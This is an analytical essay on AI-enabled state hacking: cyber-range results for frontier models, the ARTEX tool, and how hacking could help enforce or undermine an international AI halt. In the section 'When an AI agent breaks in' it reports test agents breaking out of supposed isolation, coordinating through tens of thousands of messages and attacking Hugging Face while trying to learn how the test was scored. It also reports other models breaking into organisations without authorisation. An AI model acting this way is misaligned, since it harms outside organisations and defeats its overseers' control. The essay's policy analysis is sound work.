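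CrowdStrike said in October that a China-connected group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also cites CrowdStrike as saying that a Chinese group called Vapor Panda had breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Microsoft said the state-sponsored and criminal groups using the tool included Salt Typhoon, which is known for breaking into telecom companies. Amazon linked other ARTEX activity, with moderate confidence, to Chinese groups that were stealing paid access to AI models and attacking cryptocurrency exchanges, which looks more like crime than espionage.

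The most serious allegation is that China-linked hackers used ARTEX to break into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. On 4 December, the New York Times cited American officials who were increasingly confident that this had happened. Sambad English's *China-linked hackers suspected of breaching CIA, FBI systems using AI tool* notes that none of these agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible, and that China's embassy called the claims disinformation. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system handled unclassified material, and that investigators did not yet know whether the hackers had obtained anything especially sensitive.

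Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said the attackers exploited existing weaknesses and could do only what ordinary hackers can, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

### What have tests measured?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range The Last Ones imitates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company that would take a human expert about 20 hours to carry out. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*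 reports that the model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, first tests | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls), May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
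| Zero Energy (a better-protected company), December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the difference between two and three successes means little. Mythos Preview's improvement is more interesting because it came from a later version of the same model. AISI warned that such updates can change its estimates of what the best models can do. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as partly a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer could make a model better at hacking without intending to.

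AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, based on the time they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In a year, the length would grow about threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the 4.7-month trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, so AISI needs harder tasks to measure further progress.

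AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test range with no deliberate way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts, but at a 95% confidence level, its true success rate on this range could be as low as 78% (0.78^12 is about 5%).

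A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI reported that both models did original security research, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6 Astra is the first model to be rated "Critical", OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability. A model qualifies if it can break into many well-protected real systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had.

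OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". The Zero Energy results independently support this distinction, since Astra succeeded in every attempt and Sol in none. But success on one simulated network isn't enough to conclude that Astra could defeat many real ones.

### What a range without defenders can't show

Zero Energy had automated protection but no people watching for intruders. On a real network, a security team might notice an attack halfway through and shut it down. Setting off alarms also had no consequences for the models. A spy would be much more careful, because an alarm could end an operation that took months to prepare.

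AISI's ranges also measure whether a model can reach its target, not whether it can remain there undetected. A 15-hour test provides almost no evidence about whether a model could stay inside a network for years, as Chinese hackers have done in some cases. A state watching a rival for signs of a secret AI project would want that kind of long-term access.

Zero Energy had other limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies use. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results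 don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

Other features of the test may understate the models' abilities. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or help from a human expert could improve a model's performance. Haigh also pointed out that many real companies may have weaker protection than Zero Energy.

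Existing models would stay in use during a halt. A state could keep improving the software around them, so its hacking could become more effective even while it obeyed every limit on training.

### Who can use the strongest models?

American developers try to keep their most dangerous hacking tools from attackers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards can stop a task that looks like misuse, even if the customer is doing legitimate work. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that a small group of testers got the full abilities first, and that OpenAI planned to extend access through a programme for defenders. When testers tried to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient attacker might still get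 what they need from the 8.5% of requests it didn't refuse, though each attempt gives the company another chance to notice and ban them. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's safeguards for long enough to break into several organisations.

Chinese models offer a way around these restrictions. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the Chinese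 models cost much less to run. Users can also easily remove the models' safeguards.

The gap is larger on the most difficult tasks. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, although it set a new record for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. A distilled model might pick up common skills more easily than rare ones. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

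AISI expects that open-weight models with abilities similar to those it saw in the Zero Energy test could appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. A 4-to-7-month lag behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, would put them between January and April. They could arrive later if Chinese companies continue to weaken the hacking abilities of the models they publish, or stop publishing weights. Either step would restrain Russia and criminal groups more than Beijing, which could ask the companies for the full versions.

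### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers benefit when searching for weaknesses becomes cheap, because they need only one way in. A large intelligence service could easily afford to attack 10,000 organisations at $168 each, the typical cost of a Zero Energy run. If only 1% of the attempts succeeded, it would get into 100 organisations for $1.68 million, or $16,800 each.

The low cost also makes RAND's security levels for AI developers less reassuring. A level 2 attacker might spend $10,000, which now buys about 60 Zero Energy runs. A company that built its defences against human attackers with a given budget may face a much stronger attack for the same money.

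Defenders can see their own software's code, an advantage outsiders often lack. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that tests by the security company XBOW confirmed Mythos is strong at analysing source code. If a software company uses such a model to find and repair a flaw before releasing a product, attackers never get a chance to exploit the flaw. One repair also protects every customer who installs it.

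In a British government trial, teams used frontier models over one month to search the code of nine government organisations for weaknesses, according to Intertek's *Putting frontier AI to the test* (2026). *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government's account, says the trial was part of a wider effort to improve cyber defence across the public sector.

If defenders get a model six months before attackers have one as good, they have six months to find a flaw, repair it and install the repair. A large software company can often do this, but a water company may depend on decades-old equipment that nobody can update without shutting it down. Some organisations don't install repairs even when they can, which is partly why Salt Typhoon was so successful against telecom companies before ARTEX existed.

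The NCSC blames poor maintenance as much as AI. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* quotes the agency's chief executive on "years of technical debt", meaning problems that organisations have put off fixing. The NCSC still expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

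For now, AI appears to help attackers more than defenders, at least where networks are neglected. Organisations that repair flaws quickly and watch their networks closely may eventually be safer than before. AI developers should be among them because they have the strongest models first, but the security weaknesses Anthropic admitted in August suggest they aren't yet.

A halt would probably help defenders over time. Attackers would no longer get better models every few months, while defenders could keep repairing old flaws with the models they had. New software would still introduce new flaws, and the defenders' advantage would shrink if someone stole the strongest models or secretly trained better ones.

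### Scale for the strong, skill for the weak

The best Chinese and Russian hackers could already break into well-protected organisations, so AI mainly lets them work faster and attack more targets. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI will probably make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. China, which already hacks on a huge scale, could watch many more foreign laboratories and companies at once.

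AI can also help an intelligence service use what it steals. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a victim's data, and a person needed five to 20 minutes to review the result. Such sorting would be useful to a service with millions of stolen call records and too few analysts to read them.

The most careful intelligence services may still avoid using AI agents inside their most valuable targets. The FBI says ARTEX produces so much activity that it may set off alarms, but also works so fast that defenders have little time to respond. That tradeoff suits an attacker who wants to steal data and leave, but not a spy who wants to keep access for years.

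Advanced AI makes weaker state hacking services more skilled. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complicated operations against many targets. This could help the young recruits in the GRU's Unit 29155 more than the SVR's experienced spies. So far, the benefit seems greatest against badly maintained systems, since the NCSC found that such tools didn't give attackers new capabilities. The gap between weak and strong services could narrow sharply once a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra is free to download.

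AI may also make sabotage easier. In Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on the kind of industrial control systems that run power plants and factories, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network and never reached the controls. Within weeks, a newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Human hackers have also found it difficult to get from office computers to physical machinery, and state hackers who can do it more often have more ways to damage a data centre or its power supply. However, the simulation had no engineers to respond, and in Poland the engineers' quick response kept the heating on.

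Attribution may become harder as more hackers use the same tools. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and custom software, but a spy service and a criminal gang that both use ARTEX with a Chinese model may look much alike. After an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November, the prime minister said AI had apparently helped the attackers, but the government hadn't named them. If hackers broke into an American data centre during a halt, Washington might know about the break-in within hours but still not know months later whether Beijing had ordered it.

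## Would cyber operations help enforce a halt or break it?

State hackers could help enforce a halt by finding and sabotaging secret AI projects. They could also undermine it by stealing models or interfering with inspections. A government would use the same people, and often the same hidden access, for all of these tasks, so a state that finds foreign hackers in one of its data centres can't easily tell what they came to do.

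### Spying to check compliance

Hackers can find evidence of data centres that satellites would miss. A small data centre looks like any other building from above, but its owner still orders chips, hires staff and sends messages. Hackers also don't need the host country's permission, which matters under the MIRI draft because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil.

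The draft protects some of this spying. Scher and colleagues borrow a rule from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each side checked on the other with its own intelligence equipment and promised not to interfere with the other's. Parties would also promise not to hide evidence deliberately. The commentary gives satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing as examples, which leaves the status of hacking unclear. Unlike satellite imaging, hacking requires breaking into computer systems. If the rule covered hacking, a company that expelled a foreign intruder might be breaking the treaty, which no government is likely to accept. If it didn't, both sides would probably hack anyway, without shared rules.

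Hackers might still miss the best-hidden project. A government could disconnect the project's computers from outside networks, and hackers would then have to search for traces of it among suppliers and employees. Finding none would be weak evidence that no project existed.

China may also find spying easier than the United States does. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that American laboratories have weak security, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a state that can watch for spies with few legal limits. Beijing could therefore be more confident of Washington's compliance than Washington is of Beijing's.

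Evidence from hacking is hard to share. Suppose American hackers copied the records of a forbidden training run in China. To convince other governments, Washington would have to show them the records, and Beijing could then work out how the hackers got in and close off that access. Beijing could also claim that the Americans had forged the records.

Washington could keep the records secret and use them to tell inspectors where to look. As Scher and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after governments gave it intelligence about undeclared plutonium. But North Korea refused and soon announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the draft, China could veto such a visit, and only 20 challenge inspections a year are allowed in any one country.

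Hacking into a data centre could itself cause a crisis. American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because it chose targets of little value for ordinary espionage. The choice of a data centre would not reveal an intruder's purpose in this way, since a rival might want to monitor it, steal from it or destroy it. An intruder who can see what the chips are doing may also be able to damage them.

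### The argument for mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival close to dominating the world with AI, and that the fear of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and reply to critics. It runs as follows:

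1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even be able to neutralise their nuclear forces.
2. The rivals couldn't rely on its promise to use superintelligence peacefully. They would also be in danger if it lost control.
3. They would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.
4. They could do so, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most developers have weak security, and the chips come from a fragile supply chain.
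5. A government that understood all this would expect to lose any project that looked like a bid for dominance, so it wouldn't start one.

Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and then wider hostilities. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities and accept inspections. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts before its rival finishes its project, unlike in nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack.

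Under MAIM, developers could keep improving AI until a project alarmed a rival, so it is not a halt. But the MIRI draft depends on a similar threat. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations.

### Could rivals recognise and find a dangerous project?

Deterrence works only if the other side knows what it mustn't do. Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line leaves almost no time to react. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Progress towards automated research is gradual, and a model that gets better at ordinary programming usually gets better at AI research too.

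Hendrycks and Khoja reply that going from automated research to superintelligence would probably take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. But China may be saving its access to American infrastructure for a war, which weakens this example.

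A halt would largely solve the problem of unclear red lines. The MIRI draft sets numerical limits on training runs and unmonitored clusters, so a violation would be much easier to define than a "bid for dominance". MIRI recommends earlier limits of this kind, on chipmaking or large concentrations of chips.

But a halt would make the dangerous projects harder to find. Companies in an open race build enormous data centres and publicise them, whereas a state cheating on a halt would spread its chips across smaller sites. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might hide or disperse their projects even without a halt.

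Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. In a scenario from AI Frontiers, China buys large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. The opposite mistake would be to overlook a new method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, even though they were watching the field closely. A government that feared such a surprise might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting this, might attack first.

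Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them through inspections and regular talks. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to get inspections by making a threat, but would need inspections to know when to carry it out. A halt avoids this problem if the parties agree to inspections at the start.

### Does sabotage give a state enough reason to stop?

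Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to give up. In the two-state illustration, this is right if a state loses nothing by trying and failing. But suppose a secret project is worth 0.5 if it succeeds, and the state loses 0.1 by building it whether or not it succeeds. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 80%, because the expected gain falls below 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

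Sabotage would have to be very reliable to reach 80%. A developer can save copies of a model during training and restore one after an attack. Damaging hardware at many scattered sites is also hard, and the operators could switch off their machines as soon as they noticed. MIRI also reports that in war games about AI, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. This is weak evidence because war games reflect their players' assumptions, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging cyberattacks have also been rare in real wars, even those involving states with strong hackers.

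Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival, because the rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. They add that a state which protects its project and refuses to negotiate reveals hostile intentions. That inference is risky, since a responsible developer would protect its models from theft in much the same way.

A state could strengthen the threat by also attacking things its rival values outside the AI project, but that would make war more likely. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in a 2018 policy document that it might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments treat a bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival. The MIRI draft tries to secure that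 change in advance by having parties promise not to retaliate against measured sabotage, but a state that had already broken its promise not to build superintelligence might break that one too.

Some RAND researchers want to depend less on such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making AI systems and the industry around them harder to disrupt.

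### What did Stuxnet achieve?

The best-known case of cyber sabotage against a dangerous technology is Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant, which matches the 11% that MIRI cites.

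The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration believed the wider sabotage effort had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Some experts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the damaged machines and soon enriched more uranium than before. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix.

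An equally successful attack on a secret AI project might delay it very little. Suppose a project needs 12 months, its speed depends only on how many chips it has, and an attack at the start destroys some that it can't replace.

| Share of chips destroyed | Time the project then needs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
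| 90% | 120 months | 9 years |

Sabotage could hold a project back indefinitely only if the attackers caused a year of delay every year. If each attack delayed the project by three months, for example, they would need four successful attacks a year. Each attack would probably be harder than the last, because the defenders would learn from earlier ones.

A halt would help saboteurs in one respect, because a country would struggle to replace destroyed AI chips if inspectors were tracking all new production. Iran, by contrast, made its own replacement centrifuges. China could replace chips more easily than Russia because it has its own chip industry.

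Even a two-year delay can be valuable if governments use the time. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and Stuxnet may have helped by giving diplomats longer to negotiate. But sabotage didn't end the programme, and the United States and Israel still bombed nuclear sites in 2025. American prosecutors also charged Iranian hackers with disrupting US banks from 2011 to 2013, and many analysts saw the attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet. China and Russia could retaliate far more effectively.

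### Signing a halt and stealing the model

A state could sign a halt, dismantle its own frontier projects and then steal the strongest model from another member. The MIRI draft's main limits apply to training, chips and research, so running the stolen model might not break any of them. Training it further, beyond the limits, would be a violation, but the most incriminating part of the work would already be over.

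Some people have defended stealing models, at least in an open race. Wildeford and Delaney argue that if China can steal American models, the United States is unlikely to gain a lead big enough for world domination. A supporter of MAIM replied in the comments that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between states. On this view, theft could calm a rival that would otherwise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the leading models.

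This defence of model theft mostly fails under a halt, because the leader has stopped and its rivals have less need to protect themselves with a stolen model. A theft would also shorten the time available to detect cheating and create another copy that criminals or a third state might steal.

The victim also couldn't easily tell whether an intruder was stealing or only checking compliance. If China found American hackers in a laboratory's network, the United States could say they were looking for forbidden training runs, and China could say the same about its own hackers. That excuse would be weaker for a state caught with a copy of the weights, since it wouldn't normally need the whole model to find out whether someone was training a new one.

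### Attacking the inspection system

A state that wanted to cheat could attack the inspection system. It might alter the chip register to hide a stock of chips, or defeat a monitored chip's security so that it reports a false location or false activity. It might also identify whistleblowers before they could escape, or learn which sites inspectors planned to visit. GRU officers tried to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in 2018, so such attacks are plausible.

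Scher and Thiergart assume the attackers would be well-funded states and judge many verification tools by whether they could withstand such attackers. One design encloses a monitoring processor so that tampering destroys the chip. The MIRI draft would also send everything the technical body collects to both Washington and Beijing. If each kept a copy, a hacker who changed the central register would also have to change both copies unnoticed.

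Attackers might want to cause a false alarm rather than hide anything. A third state could provoke Washington into preparing to retaliate by making it look as if China had switched off its monitoring equipment. Russia might gain from such a quarrel if it were outside the halt.

Attackers could target some of the draft's safeguards. Operators must switch off AI chips if the technical body can't confirm what the chips are doing, so an attacker who disabled the monitors could shut down a data centre that was obeying every rule. A short grace period before shutdown, with inspectors on site, would reduce this risk without giving a cheat much time to train anything. The draft also suggests equipment that would let the council disable chips remotely, and anyone who gained control of it could disable AI services across a whole country. Separate controls for each data centre would limit the damage.

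### When an AI agent breaks in

AI agents make it harder to establish who was behind an attack, because they can break into a system that nobody told them to attack. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. An investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR said the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

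That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. An American developer's AI agents also entered an Australian government portal without authorisation. None of these incidents is known to have been a government operation.

If something similar targeted a data centre in Guizhou during a halt, Chinese investigators would find hundreds of coordinated intruders running on an American model and American servers. The intruders would focus on AI and wouldn't ask for money. All of this would fit an American intelligence operation. The White House might first hear about the break-in from Beijing and truthfully deny ordering it, but it would also deny an operation it had ordered.

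Even good investigators could often blame the wrong party. Suppose a rival state is behind 10 of every 100 serious break-ins at AI facilities, and criminals or runaway agents are behind the other 90. If investigators judge each case correctly 90% of the time, they rightly accuse the rival in nine cases and wrongly accuse it in another nine, so half of their accusations against it are false.

The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, the company disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. If Hugging Face's government had complained on the 16th, OpenAI's finding would have come one day before the deadline for an explanation. Anthropic's disclosure came months after the earliest break-in, although the company may have noticed some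 of the break-ins sooner.

A government could also use agents to sabotage a rival's data centre and blame a careless company. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney asked whom a state should punish if a swarm with no clear operator attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is. That may be true, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it could still retaliate against the wrong country.

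A halt would reduce one source of such accidents, since developers would have fewer new models to test. But the agents already in use would remain, including those that companies use to search for security flaws.

### What could an incident channel do?

The channel that Washington and Beijing approved in September could help most in the first hours of an incident. Washington could tell Beijing that an American company had lost control of some AI agents, which servers they were using and when the company would shut them down. Beijing could ask about a suspicious break-in before deciding how to respond. To do this quickly, both governments would need officials on duty who knew which companies to call.

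A government couldn't use the channel to report what it didn't know. In the Hugging Face case, an official calling Beijing on 14 July might have had nothing useful to say. Independent confirmation might also come too late, since METR published its findings more than six weeks after the attack. Developers could speed up an investigation by keeping tamper-resistant records of what their agents do and giving outside experts immediate access to those records.

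A bilateral channel also leaves out other victims. If American agents broke into a Russian power company, Moscow would need its own way to reach Washington. Governments would benefit from using the channel for minor incidents too, because a country that had honestly reported embarrassing accidents for years would be more believable during a serious one.

### What an agreement might say about hacking

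An agreement could protect monitoring by letting states use satellites, intercept signals and collect information from outside a data centre, while banning them from changing data, damaging equipment or interfering with inspectors' systems. A state could still expel any intruder it found. Parties couldn't always tell whether an intruder meant to obey these limits, but they would have agreed on what counts as a violation.

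The agreement could also ban the theft of model weights and the use of stolen copies. Xi's 2015 promise on commercial hacking shows how easily such a ban could fail without verification. The ban would work best at declared data centres, where inspectors could check which models were running, and worst on a small hidden cluster. An agreed penalty would still help, because members wouldn't have to argue after each theft about whether it counted as ordinary espionage.

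Minimum security requirements for stored models would do more, because they don't depend on the thief's good faith. States could require RAND's security level 4 at first and level 5 when it becomes feasible, and limit how many data centres hold copies of the strongest models. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside secure data centres and monitoring those sites closely. The main burden would fall on companies that serve customers from sites around the world.

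The MIRI draft already limits sabotage in some useful ways. A state that takes Protective Actions must immediately, or as soon as security permits, explain publicly why it acted, name its targets and say when it will stop. The council then reviews whether the action was necessary and proportionate. These rules would make it easier for the victim to distinguish enforcement from the start of a war, but only after the attacker identified itself. A state that wanted to sabotage the same project again would have a reason to delay that disclosure.

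Better security would also make sabotage harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence by sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and disrupt. Under a halt, inspectors could do much of the watching, so laboratories wouldn't need to stay open to foreign spies. But inspectors couldn't disrupt a project if its government expelled them. Other states would then have to cut off its chips or bomb its data centres, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence that rests on missiles alone dangerously unstable.
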